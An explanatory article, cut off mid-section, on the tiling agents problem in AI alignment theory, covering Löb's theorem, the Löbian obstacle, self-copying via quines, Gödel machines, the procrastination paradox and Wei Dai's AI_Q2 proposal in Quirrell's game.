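# Self-copying and exhaustive inspection as trivial ways for an agent to trust its successor

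## How an agent decides whether to trust its successor

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code or write other programs that act in its place. Before it does either, it needs a rule for deciding which new programs are acceptable. The agent that decides is the parent, and the program it builds or turns itself into is the successor. The successor will later face the same kind of choice, as will its own successor, so the rule has to keep working through a long line of agents that all apply it. Two trivial rules meet this requirement: building only exact copies of oneself, and inspecting everything the successor could do. Both are of limited use, but they are of interest because more ambitious rules run into a problem in mathematical logic.

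Much of the theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The central paper is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013). MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a later paper on the same subject, describes the aim as reliable reasoning about an agent's future versions, even those far more intelligent than the agent itself. An agent can't expect to predict each action of a more intelligent successor, so it needs a more general basis for trust.

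### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat an agent's changes to itself as a special case of building something. For example, an agent that wants a road might give itself stronger arms to lift the paving stones. One can just as well describe this as building a new agent that has the same goals and stronger arms and replaces the original.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) model an agent that makes an observation and then picks an action. The action determines both what happens outside the agent (for example, a robot arm moves) and what program the agent will run afterwards. Leaving its code unchanged is therefore one of the agent's choices, and the agent reasons about it with the same tools it would use for a radical redesign. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019),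 a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, likewise treats an agent's future self as part of its environment.

A decision rule tiles if it can approve successors that use the same rule, generation after generation. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* compares such successors, which are very similar to their parents, to repeating tiles on a plane. The comparison is apt because most self-modifications should be small. An agent that speeds up its memory has no reason to change its goals or the mathematics it believes in, and it would be odd to study agents that could make only drastic changes. Even if a program might do better to design something new from scratch and switch to it in one step, a rule that forces a drastic change for every improvement, however small, is a problem.

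### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the 2013 paper has a goal, G, and a harmless default outcome, which is what happens if it does nothing. It takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that the action either leads to G or leaves the default in place. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it is safe.

Good evidence is enough for most purposes, but an agent has reason to demand proof because the risk of error accumulates along a chain of successors. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% risk of ruining the agent's goals, the chance of the goals surviving a hundred rewrites would be about 37%. A proof from true axioms carries no such risk at each step. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is a natural one for reasoning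 about source code, which is what a successor consists of.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the proof-based agent because AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. This is a reason to doubt the agent as a blueprint, but a weaker reason to doubt proofs as a condition for changing code, an idea that still has defenders. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in software verification and in language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification.

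Proofs need a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules, and a computer can check it. Although PA is about numbers, it can also express facts about proofs, because sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers. For any sentence φ in the language of PA, there is another sentence, □φ, which means "there is a proof of φ in PA".

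A theory with a false axiom proves false sentences, so provability doesn't guarantee truth. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. To prove its own soundness, a theory would have to prove □φ → φ (if φ has a proof, then φ holds) for every sentence φ.

### Löb's theorem

No consistent theory T at least as strong as PA can prove, for every sentence φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this conditional, written □φ → φ, only if T already proves φ.

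The argument depends on a self-referential sentence L. For any φ, one can construct L so that T proves it equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ".

1. If L has a proof, then so does "□L → φ", because T proves the two equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, then T also proves that it has one, since checking a proof is mechanical. So □L gives □□L.
3. Putting these together, if L has a proof then φ has a proof. T itself can follow this reasoning, so T proves □L → □φ.
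4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ, which is just what L amounts to, so T proves L.
5. Having a proof of L, T also proves □L, and with □L → φ it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then any theory that proves its own soundness also proves that 0 = 1. An agent can still check particular proofs. As a commenter on *AI reflection problem*, an early forum discussion of the subject, pointed out, the original agent can verify any given proof that its modified self produces. But to have a reason for the modification, it needs the same assurance about every possible proof in advance, and Löb's theorem forbids that.

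This collapse seems to extend beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, once those logics allow self-referential sentences.

### Where the parent's argument breaks

Suppose the parent reasons in theory T and the successor in theory T′, and both act only on proofs of safety. The parent would like to argue as follows:

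1. The successor takes an action only if it has found a proof in T′ that the action is safe.
2. If T′ proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe, and it is safe to build the successor.

The parent can learn how its successor decides by reading the source code, but the code doesn't show that the proofs the successor finds will be right. That requires the middle line, which is the claim that T′ is sound, at least for sentences about safety. The parent has to prove this claim in T. If T′ and T are the same theory, then by Löb's theorem, a T that proved the claim would also prove that every action is safe, which would make it useless for choosing actions. This is the Löbian obstacle: a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness, so a proof-based agent cannot give general trust to a successor that uses the same theory.

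Fallenstein and Soares use a somewhat richer setting to show exactly where the gap lies. Their agent has an untrusted part that suggests actions with proofs, a trusted part that verifies the proofs, and a fallback policy for when no valid proof is found. Each proof must show that the suggested action does at least as well as the fallback in expected utility. To justify its successor, the parent needs premises about the world: that the action really installs the new program and that the new fallback is no worse than the old one. It can have these premises, but it also needs the successor's theory, T′, to be sound. If the parent's theory, T, proves this soundness when T′ = T, it also proves that the new fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

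A toy version shows the same failure in a simpler setting. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, the forum writer cousin_it imagines a program that is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every later successor. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) examines the natural design, a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor if it finds a proof that the successor is good. Here, a program is good if, in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it, every program takes the chocolate.

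To accept itself, the program would have to prove that any program it can prove good really is good. If it could prove this for a program that refuses chocolate, then by Löb's theorem its theory would also prove that the refusing program is good, which is false. So if the theory is sound, the program rejects itself. Someone outside the system who trusts the theory can see that the program is good, but the program can't use that argument.

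According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a parent that tries to work out what its successor will actually do, instead of relying on the general premise, cannot rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the parent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers letting the successor think but not act, as a theorem-proving assistant to the original agent. That makes the problem easier, and in a self-modifying machine it could amount to forbidding changes to certain parts of the code. If the successor may act, the parent has to endorse in advance any judgement the successor might make, though it cannot affirm the soundness of even its own reasoning.

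The parent also cannot simply adopt the missing premise as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that has such an axiom and wants someone to press a button, but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory, without the extra axiom, cannot justify waiting and so presses the button. The obstacle to trusting a successor therefore also prevents this paradox, and a repair that merely removes the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

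### The shrinking chain of theories

A proof-based parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆ is sound, so it can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares give the same count, with set theory as T₀ instead of PA.

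A higher starting point doesn't help much. An agent could start with a theory above all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest, but its first successor has to use a particular one of them, say the millionth, and each later successor has to use a lower one. Starting at a higher infinite ordinal only postpones this, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

The agents also lose mathematical ability with each level down. In a well-known game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones, and every computable strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but proving it for all heights at once takes the next theory up. A successor one level down therefore can't prove some theorems that its parent could, even though the process is meant to produce better agents. Some repairs let the line of successors continue indefinitely, in some cases by restricting the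 kind of claim an agent accepts from its successor.

### Rules that tile without improving anything

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that must always return a verdict on a proposed update, and proves that no such gate can approve all genuine improvements and nothing else. The proof builds a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. A reliable gate, which approves only genuine improvements, must therefore reject some of them. The Löbian obstacle concerns which ones. A proof-based agent, even a perfectly reliable one, rejects a successor that uses the same theory and rule as the agent, which is the case that tiling is about.

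The definition of tiling requires a rule to approve successors that use the same rule, but it doesn't require those successors to be better at anything. Two trivial rules meet this definition. Under the copy rule, a parent approves a successor only if the successor's source code is identical to its own. Under exhaustive checking, a parent approves a successor only after examining each thing the successor could do.

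Self-copying and exhaustive inspection are degenerate solutions because they satisfy the formal definition of tiling but allow no real self-improvement. They are paired here for convenience, and the pairing is not an established classification. The goal they miss is hard to state precisely. In cousin_it's wording, the problem is how an AI can create successors "at least as smart" as itself, but an exact copy just meets that standard. A commenter on *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* asks for "nontrivial self-improvement, not just self-reproduction", but says they have no idea how to formalize that.

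## Building only exact copies of oneself

To apply the copy rule, an agent has to compare a successor's source code with its own, but it isn't obvious that a program can contain its own source code. If a program stored its whole text as a quotation, that quotation would be part of the text, so it would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on without end.

### How a program gets hold of its own text

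A program can copy itself by reading the file that holds it, or without outside help by quining. *Quines*, an introductory page on a Stanford site, defines a quine as a program that prints itself when run. On some systems an empty program is a quine, because both its text and its output are empty. One such program won in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose rules now forbid empty programs.

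A less trivial quine needs two lines of the programming language Python:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The string `t` is a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking where `t` itself belongs (`\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign). The template doesn't need to contain itself, because the second line replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of `t` when the program runs. The second line then prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above.

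*Machine Self-Reference* illustrates the idea with a robot that has a transparent front and stands near a mirror and a board. The robot sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. Since the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete description of itself without an infinite regress.

A program that follows the copy rule uses the same trick, but it compares the text with something instead of printing it:

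```
template  = "..."   # this whole program, with a gap for this string
my_source = fill_gap(template, quote(template))

if the question is "Would you like some chocolate?":
    answer yes
if the question is "Do you accept program Y as your successor?":
    answer yes if Y == my_source, otherwise no
```

The last line is the copy rule. The program compares two texts character by character, without running Y or analyzing what Y would do.

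### Three programs that keep saying yes to chocolate

The two questions in the pseudocode are from cousin_it's chocolate problem, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program is a winner if it and every later successor say yes to chocolate, and otherwise it is a loser. cousin_it gives three simple winners, all of which always say yes to chocolate. They differ in the successors they accept:

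- The loner accepts nobody.
- The copier accepts a program only if its source code is identical to the copier's own.
- The prover accepts a program only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the program is a winner.

The loner wins because it has no successors that could go wrong, but it doesn't tile, since it never approves a successor. cousin_it rejects the loner as too restrictive.

The prover looks like the best of the three. It can accept programs that differ greatly from itself, and for the right reason. cousin_it also gives it an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so it never misses a proof for lack of computing time. It still rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle, which is that PA can't prove that every program it proves to be a winner really is one.

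The copier accepts an exact copy of itself because the two texts match. Its approval doesn't depend on what Peano Arithmetic can prove, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

cousin_it compares the three programs to strategies in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. The loner corresponds to a program that always defects, the prover to one that tries to simulate its opponent, and the copier to one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, cousin_it argues that the resemblance is more than an analogy. An agent that deals with another and an agent that builds a successor both need assurance that a program as complex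 as themselves will serve their goals, and neither can get it by understanding the other program completely.

The copier's weakness in the game is that two programmers who both want cooperation, but write the same strategy in slightly different words, will produce programs that defect against each other. The copy rule is in one respect safer for building successors than for dealing with strangers. As commenters on the same post point out, a stranger could show fake source code, whereas a parent can inspect the program it has just made. The rule still works only if the program that runs is the one whose text the parent compared.

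### Why a line of copies is safe

The copier's safety follows by induction. Take any line of programs that starts with the copier and in which each program accepts the next.

1. The first program is the copier, so it has the copier's text.
2. Suppose that some program in the line has the copier's text. It then accepts only programs with that same text, so the next program has it too.
3. So every program in the line has the copier's text. Programs with the same text give the same answer to the same question, and the copier says yes to chocolate, so they all do.

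A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a 2012 forum post, notes that the safety of a program like this is easy to prove in PA. The argument needs only facts about comparing strings and running a program, together with ordinary induction. It never infers "the successor is safe" from "there is a proof that the successor is safe", which is the step where the prover fails.

So the prover accepts the copier but rejects itself. It can hand over to a program that will never change again, but not to one that would evaluate successors as the prover does. The copier rejects both the prover and the loner because their texts differ from its own.

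The copier doesn't need to contain the argument, a theory of arithmetic, a theorem about soundness or a concept of a winner. The programmer, or whoever else approved the first copy, has already done the reasoning, and the copier only preserves the result. The conclusion therefore depends on the first program. A program that always refuses chocolate and accepts only exact copies tiles just as well, and the same induction shows that every program in its line will refuse chocolate.

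In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Benja Fallenstein tests such rules in a game against a devious opponent, Professor Quirrell. The player starts with a score of one. In each round Quirrell presents a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct. If the player doubles, that program makes the next decision, so the player should double only when the program is safe. A program is safe if neither it nor any program it later accepts will ever self-destruct.

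A player that uses the copy rule doubles when Quirrell presents the player's own source code and otherwise takes the winnings. If Quirrell presents that code ten times and then something else, the player leaves with 1,024 points. A player that relies on a shrinking chain of theories and starts seven levels above PA can double only seven times that way, for 128 points. But if Quirrell opens with a safe program whose source code differs from the player's, the copy-rule player leaves with one point. Fallenstein grants that a program can recognize itself as safe by quining, but doesn't think this helps anyone write interesting self-modifying programs. If the proposals came from a part of the AI that looks for improvements, an AI using the copy rule would accept only the proposal to change nothing.

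### A copy judged by its consequences

An agent that judges its successors by their consequences finds it surprisingly hard to approve an exact copy of itself, even though the copy will do just what the agent would have done. The best-known design for such an agent is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) presents in *Gödel Machines* as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code.

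A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove a target theorem about each one:

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

Here u is the machine's utility, for example its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. When the proof searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher. The machine has axioms that describe its hardware and its own initial code. Schmidhuber sees no fundamental problem in this, because software can include a program that prints the software.

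The right-hand side, the value of leaving the code alone, includes the value of any better rewrite the machine may find later, because the machine goes on searching. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for any alternative the search would produce later. The theorem requires the machine's formal theory to be consistent, which an outsider can assume but the machine can't prove.

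Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine in terms of their own agent, which has an untrusted suggester, a trusted verifier and a fallback policy. The Gödel machine's fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. They treat a machine that takes no action as rewriting itself into an identical machine.

A Gödel machine that considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory can't verify that the new machine's theory is consistent, because that theory is also its own. This applies to exact copies as well as redesigns. In a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gives the example of an AI that can either make a copy of itself, which will then go out into the world, or do nothing. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the AI can't prove that the copy won't do something worse than doing nothing.

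The other problem arises when the machine compares an action with staying the same. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if the machine's theory were inconsistent, the verifier might accept any action, from the worst to the best, as long as the suggester found a proof that used the contradiction. The machine can't rule out that its future self would accept the best action this way, so it can't prove that any given action is strictly better than staying the same. It may therefore stay the same only because it can't exclude a lucky mistake by its future self.

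This seems a little too strong as a general claim. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine in a long, unrewarding set-up phase that could instead be pressing a lever that yields the maximum reward every time. Any delay loses reward that the machine can never make up, even if its later self finds the best policy by accident. So the machine should be able to prove that it is better to start pressing at once, without first proving its theory consistent.

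Another of Schmidhuber's examples looks less secure. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. But if the theory is inconsistent, a faster search may only lead to a disastrous rewrite sooner, and a machine that can't exclude an inconsistency has to allow for this. Most improvements to the machine's own reasoning are more like the faster search than the lever.

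Schmidhuber also describes a more relaxed machine, which replaces ">" with "≥" and so accepts any rewrite that provably doesn't make things worse. This machine could approve an exact copy. Ignoring the time copying takes, installing the copy has the same outcome as staying the same, and any theory can prove that a quantity is at least as large as itself. The proof would also work for a badly flawed machine, because it depends only on the two programs being identical. The obstacle returns when the agent compares its copy with some independent standard, such as doing nothing. Copying tiles as a special rule about identity, which an agent that judges all its actions by their consequences does not have.

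### What the copy rule rejects

cousin_it's objection to the copier is that it is too sensitive to implementation details. Suppose that a programmer corrects the spelling of a comment, a note in the source code that the computer ignores. The new program behaves exactly like the old one in every situation, but the texts differ by a letter, so the copier turns it down.

If the agent compares compiled programs (the machine code that the computer runs), it may also reject the output of a newer compiler, even though the source code is unchanged. If it compares source code instead, it could accept a program that behaves differently because a faulty compiler mistranslated the same source. The induction assumes that a program's text determines its behaviour, which is harmless in the chocolate problem but not always true of real computers.

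Changing hardware raises the same difficulty. The copy rule allows an agent to install its own code on a faster computer with more memory, which may be the only useful upgrade the rule permits. But a Gödel machine's code includes axioms that describe its hardware. An exact copy on a different computer would start with false axioms about that computer, and correcting them would make the copy inexact.

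An agent that learns must also decide whether its memory counts as part of its text. If it does, the agent stops matching its original as soon as it learns anything, and a copy has to include everything the agent knows at the moment of copying. If it doesn't, two agents with the same code may hold different beliefs, so matching text no longer guarantees that they will behave alike.

The drawback is clearest when the copier needs a bug fix. Suppose that it crashes whenever someone asks about a successor whose code is longer than a million characters. A corrected version would be better by any standard, but the copier rejects it because it is different. The bug then persists through every generation, along with any mistake in the agent's goals. The copier can't relax the copy rule either, since a program with a more lenient rule wouldn't be an exact copy. Its designers therefore have to get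 everything right before the first copy, and self-modifying agents are attractive largely because they avoid that requirement.

### The same choice, made again

Exact copies also repeat their parent's decisions, and a choice that is reasonable once can be ruinous when repeated. A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* imagines that Quirrell leaves the player's program unchanged and offers it a bet that carries a tiny chance of self-destruction and otherwise doubles its score. If the player accepts, the next player is the same program facing the same offer, so it accepts too. With a risk of one in a thousand per round, the chance of surviving 5,000 rounds is below 1%. Each bet raises the expected score, so an agent that considers only the current bet has no reason to stop. The commenter also considers a player that can remember how many offers it has had, which could run the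 same code each time and still stop after a fixed number of rounds because its memory would be different.

The procrastination paradox, in which an agent never gets round to pressing a button, works in a similar way, because waiting leaves both the agent's code and its situation unchanged. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pressing the button has a value of 1, and waiting has whatever value the agent's next choice has. The agent presses by default and may wait only if it proves that waiting is worth at least 1. With the extra axiom that whatever its successor proves is true, the agent can prove that waiting is worth that much, and so can each identical successor. They all wait, so the value of waiting depends only on the value of further waiting, and no agent ever presses the button.

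Giving each successor a different theory wouldn't help. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if an infinite series of theories extends PA and each theory proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. This means they are true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can prove that the button gets pressed at some step even if the agents never press it at any ordinary step, because the step can be one of the extra numbers, which the agents never reach.

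The copy rule needs no such axiom, so it doesn't push an agent into this reasoning, but an agent that follows the rule can still put off pressing the button forever. If a program with no clock or memory waits once, it waits every time, and so do its copies. The induction for the copier works because each program in the line says yes to chocolate whenever anyone asks. It doesn't show that the button will eventually get pressed, since each program can leave the pressing to a later one. To get the button pressed, the programmer has to make the first program press it or include something, such as a deadline, that will make a later copy act differently.

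An agent could also avoid the trap by taking into account that its copies will choose as it does. Wei Dai points out that updateless decision theory already works this way. An agent following it chooses a single policy for responding to its inputs, assuming that all its copies will follow the same policy. In the button example, it would compare a line of agents that all press the button with a line in which they all wait and the button is never pressed. The agent also doesn't need to prove from scratch that its copy will do no worse than nothing, because it already considered the copy's behavior when choosing its own policy.

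## Accepting equivalent programs, and the objection to a special rule for oneself

The copy rule compares texts, so it rejects a program that differs from its parent only in a corrected comment, even though only the successor's behaviour matters. A looser rule would accept any program that provably behaves like the parent, or that is provably no more reckless. Several people proposed such rules in the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the post in which Benja Fallenstein described the game against Professor Quirrell.

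### What the game tests

A player in Quirrell's game can take the winnings, self-destruct (losing everything), or double down, which hands the next decision to the program Quirrell has just shown. Fallenstein calls a program safe for n steps if nothing Quirrell presents in the next n rounds can lead to self-destruction. If there is a way to cause self-destruction, Quirrell will find it.

The game is deliberately simple. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so the player never has to decide which of two safe programs is better, a comparison that causes trouble for the Gödel machine. A commenter asked whether a large enough score could justify a coin flip between winning it and self-destructing. Fallenstein replied that the game must assume no score is large enough. Fallenstein also worried that a player who doubled forever would never collect anything, so at first gave Quirrell a small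 chance of stopping the game in each round. Luke Somers pointed out that this was unnecessary, because Quirrell can end the game at any time by presenting a program that takes the winnings.

### Looser tests than identical text

One commenter generalizes the copy rule by replacing "has the same text" with any computable test that matches two programs only if they behave alike. Identical text is the strictest such test, and a looser one might ignore comments and variable names. For each test, there is a program that doubles down on any program the test matches to it and otherwise takes the winnings. In the first round, the player looks for a proof that Quirrell's program behaves like any of these programs, and doubles down if it finds one.

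This player does better than the copier when Quirrell starts with a safe program in unfamiliar wording, because it can join whatever family of programs Quirrell has picked. But each later program accepts only programs that behave exactly as it does. Successors can have corrected comments and faster code, but they will all make the same decisions.

Another commenter suggests keeping only an outer shell fixed. The shell would be an interpreter for a programming language called Truly Safe, which has no instruction for self-destruction. The interpreter takes the winnings whenever the next program is not also in Truly Safe. A player can accept any program in this form after reading its first few characters, however much the programs differ otherwise. Fallenstein answers that such a player would probably have to turn down the first program Quirrell shows, whereas the challenge is to recognize safety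 that isn't obvious. The idea also depends on knowing in advance which instructions are dangerous. This is easy in a game with one forbidden move, but much harder for a robot that can do harm with the same arm movements it uses to do good.

### Wei Dai's program, line by line

Wei Dai's proposal, AI_Q2, lets successors differ from their parent in how they decide. It uses the same theories as the shrinking chain: T₀, which is Peano arithmetic (PA), then T₁, T₂ and so on. There is a version of the program for every number n:

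```
AI_Q2(n), when Quirrell shows it program p:

    among the first n^^^n theorems of Tₙ, look for this one:
        "For every program q:
            p does not self-destruct when it sees q, and
            if p doubles down on q, then so does AI_Q2(m), for some m."

    if the theorem is there, double down
    otherwise, take the winnings
```

The number n sets both the theory and the length of the search. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high. No computer could finish such a search. The limit is there only to make the program's behaviour well defined, since a search without one might never end.

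The theorem begins with "for every program q" because Quirrell may present any program to p in the next round. Rather than testing p on each q, AI_Q2 looks for a single proof that covers them all, which it may be able to derive from p's source code.

The requirement that p not self-destruct covers p's own move, and the requirement about doubling down covers all the moves after it. AI_Q2 checks only whether p ever doubles down on a program that every version of AI_Q2 would refuse. Checking instead whether p doubles down only on safe programs would lead to the Löbian obstacle if p relies on proofs of safety. To state its condition, AI_Q2 has to refer to its own source code, which it does by quining, like the copier.

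Suppose that AI_Q2(3) sees AI_Q2(4). It has to prove two things:

1. AI_Q2(4) never self-destructs. This is clear from the code, which contains only the other two moves.
2. If AI_Q2(4) doubles down on q, then some version of AI_Q2 does. AI_Q2(4) is itself such a version, so m can be 4.

The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on what T₄ proves or whether T₄ is sound. AI_Q2(3) can approve a successor with a stronger theory and a longer search than its own, whereas the shrinking chain allows only weaker theories. Wei Dai notes that AI_Q2(3) should also accept AI_Q2(4^^^^4), as well as versions rewritten to be faster or smaller, as long as it can prove them equivalent to the original.

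The condition still excludes reckless programs. A program that doubles down on everything never self-destructs by its own move, but it would double down on a program that self-destructs. No version of AI_Q2 would do that, provided AI_Q2's theory is sound.

A cautious program that always takes the winnings passes easily, because it never doubles down and so there is nothing to check after its own move. The copier also passes, though the reason is less obvious. One commenter observes that it follows from Löb's theorem. Let C be the claim that the copier meets AI_Q2's condition.

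1. The copier never self-destructs, and it doubles down only on itself. So C is true if some version of AI_Q2 doubles down on the copier.
2. A version of AI_Q2 doubles down on the copier if it finds a proof of C. If PA proves C, then some version searches far enough to find the proof.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if C has a proof, then C".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Löb's theorem is what prevents the prover in the chocolate problem from accepting itself. Here it supplies a proof that AI_Q2 can use.

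### Why a comparison is enough

To show that AI_Q2 is safe, an outsider has to assume that everything the theories prove is true. Every version of AI_Q2 meets the condition. If some program in the line meets it and doubles down on q, then some version of AI_Q2 would also double down on q, so one of the theories proves that q meets the condition. Since that theory is sound, q does meet it. Every program in the line therefore meets the condition, and none of them self-destructs.

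AI_Q2 doesn't need this argument to make its decisions. It proves only that any risk the new program takes is one that some version of AI_Q2 would accept. If one of the theories is unsound, the new program may be dangerous, but then so was the AI_Q2 family from the start. A commenter likens this to a proof of relative consistency, which shows that one theory is consistent if another one is. Logicians can often give such a proof where Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a direct one.

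The same commenter also thought that if AI_Q2 used one strong theory throughout, it would accept a counterpart with a weaker theory that AI_Q2's code doesn't mention. Acceptance seemed to depend on whether one theory proves a certain formula whenever the other does. Another participant objected that the two programs look for different formulas, since each formula contains a description of the program that uses it, and the commenter admitted the mistake.

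The original answer still seems to be right if the search limits are large enough. Let D be the claim that the weak program doubles down only where some version of the strong one would, and suppose that the strong theory proves D. Whenever the weak program accepts q, it has a proof that q takes no risk the weak program would refuse. The strong theory contains the weak one, so this is also a proof in the strong theory. Together with D, it yields a proof that q takes no risk the strong program would refuse, so some version of the strong program accepts q. Hence the strong theory proves "if D has a proof, then D", and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

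### How far the successors can improve

A commenter asks what AI_Q2 gains from its series of theories, when its designer could have picked one trustworthy theory, such as standard set theory, at the start. Wei Dai concedes that the numbering may give only "an illusion of self-improvement", because no version can go beyond Tω, the theory that combines all the others.

AI_Q2 still rejects a contrived program q that reads whatever Quirrell presents as if it were a proof, self-destructs if it is a valid proof of a contradiction in Tω, and otherwise takes the winnings. If Tω is consistent, no such proof exists and q is safe. But proving that q never self-destructs would prove that Tω is consistent, which Tω can't do, so no version of AI_Q2 accepts q. A successor with an extra axiom stating that Tω is consistent would accept q, and AI_Q2 would reject the successor for that reason, although the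 successor is right. So before the first agent starts, the designer has to choose all the mathematics that the line of agents will ever trust.

Fallenstein's broader concern is that if an agent wants a successor that gets better results than it does with limited computing power, it shouldn't restrict that successor to actions it would take itself. For example, if a chess program accepted only upgrades that never played a move it would reject, it might become faster but would never find a better move.

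AI_Q2 is less rigid than that because it compares the successor with all versions of itself, including those with much longer searches. The equivalent chess program could accept an upgrade that plays any move the old program would have found with more time. Fallenstein similarly grants that Wei Dai's approach might allow a series of better and better agents if larger values of n bring a program closer to an ideal maximizer of expected utility. Fallenstein isn't confident in either intuition. After seeing AI_Q2, Fallenstein was no longer certain that quining couldn't help with the real problem, but still thought it unlikely.

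AI_Q2 is therefore a doubtful example of a degenerate solution. It allows real improvement in speed and in search depth, but only in ways its designer provided for.

### A successor the parent can't predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected instead that quining worked only because a copy is perfectly predictable. In the same discussion, he wrote that many kinds of agent will trust a successor if they can know exactly what it will do in every relevant situation. The difficult case is a parent that has to trust its successor in general, because a parent that can work out all of its successor's actions beforehand can't be building anything smarter than itself. If he was right about why quining worked, it would not address this case.

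A commenter who had a quining solution of their own replied with a version of the game in which prediction is impossible:

- In round n, the current program receives the number n and the next program in encrypted form.
- The key is f(n), where f is a function that takes longer and longer to compute as n grows. Encryption flips the bits of the program's text wherever the key has a 1, so anyone who can compute the key can flip them back.
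- The time limit in round n is C₀ + C₁ × (the time that the fastest method needs to compute f(n)), where C₀ and C₁ are constants.
- The player submits the first program, which has to work within the limit for round 0.

Suppose the time limit is one second in round 0 and f(50) takes an hour to compute. With a suitable C₁, the program in round 50 has enough time to compute the key, decrypt the text and make its decision. The first program has only one second, so it can't decrypt what its successor will receive in round 50 or simulate the successor's decision. It can simulate its successors' decisions for at most the first few rounds, while f still takes little time to compute.

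The copier also wins this game once it has a decryption step. The induction that shows it is safe requires only that each program in the line decrypts the text, compares it with its own and refuses anything different, so it holds whichever programs Quirrell presents. The commenter thinks Wei Dai's program would also work.

Another participant suggests a simple program for playing this version of the game. It takes its time limit as an input, spends almost all of that time looking for a proof that it is equivalent to the next program, and doubles down if it finds one. Because the limit rises each round, later programs can accept rewrites that earlier ones didn't have time to check.

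Quining therefore doesn't require foresight. In a later exchange about his and Marcello Herreshoff's paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky agreed that AI_Q2 respects the Vingean principle that the parent should not need to know the successor's exact actions in advance. AI_Q2 proves something about every q at once, without working out what p will do with any particular one. He objects to AI_Q2 because it has a special rule for changing itself.

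### The naturalistic principle

When Wei Dai posted AI_Q2, he asked what the game leaves out, given that quining solves it but not the real problem. Yudkowsky answered that in the real problem, replacing oneself is continuous with everything else an agent does. Every quining approach that he and Herreshoff had considered used one rule for modifying the agent and another for acting in its environment. The 2013 paper turned this objection into the naturalistic principle, that an agent should judge building or changing an agent by the same rule as any other action.

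Quirrell's game can't bring out the difference, because successors come into being in only one way, when a player doubles down. The proof-based agent from the 2013 paper, which has a goal G and reasons in a theory T, also acts in the world. With a quining rule added, its criterion would have two parts:

```
Outside test, for an action a in the world:
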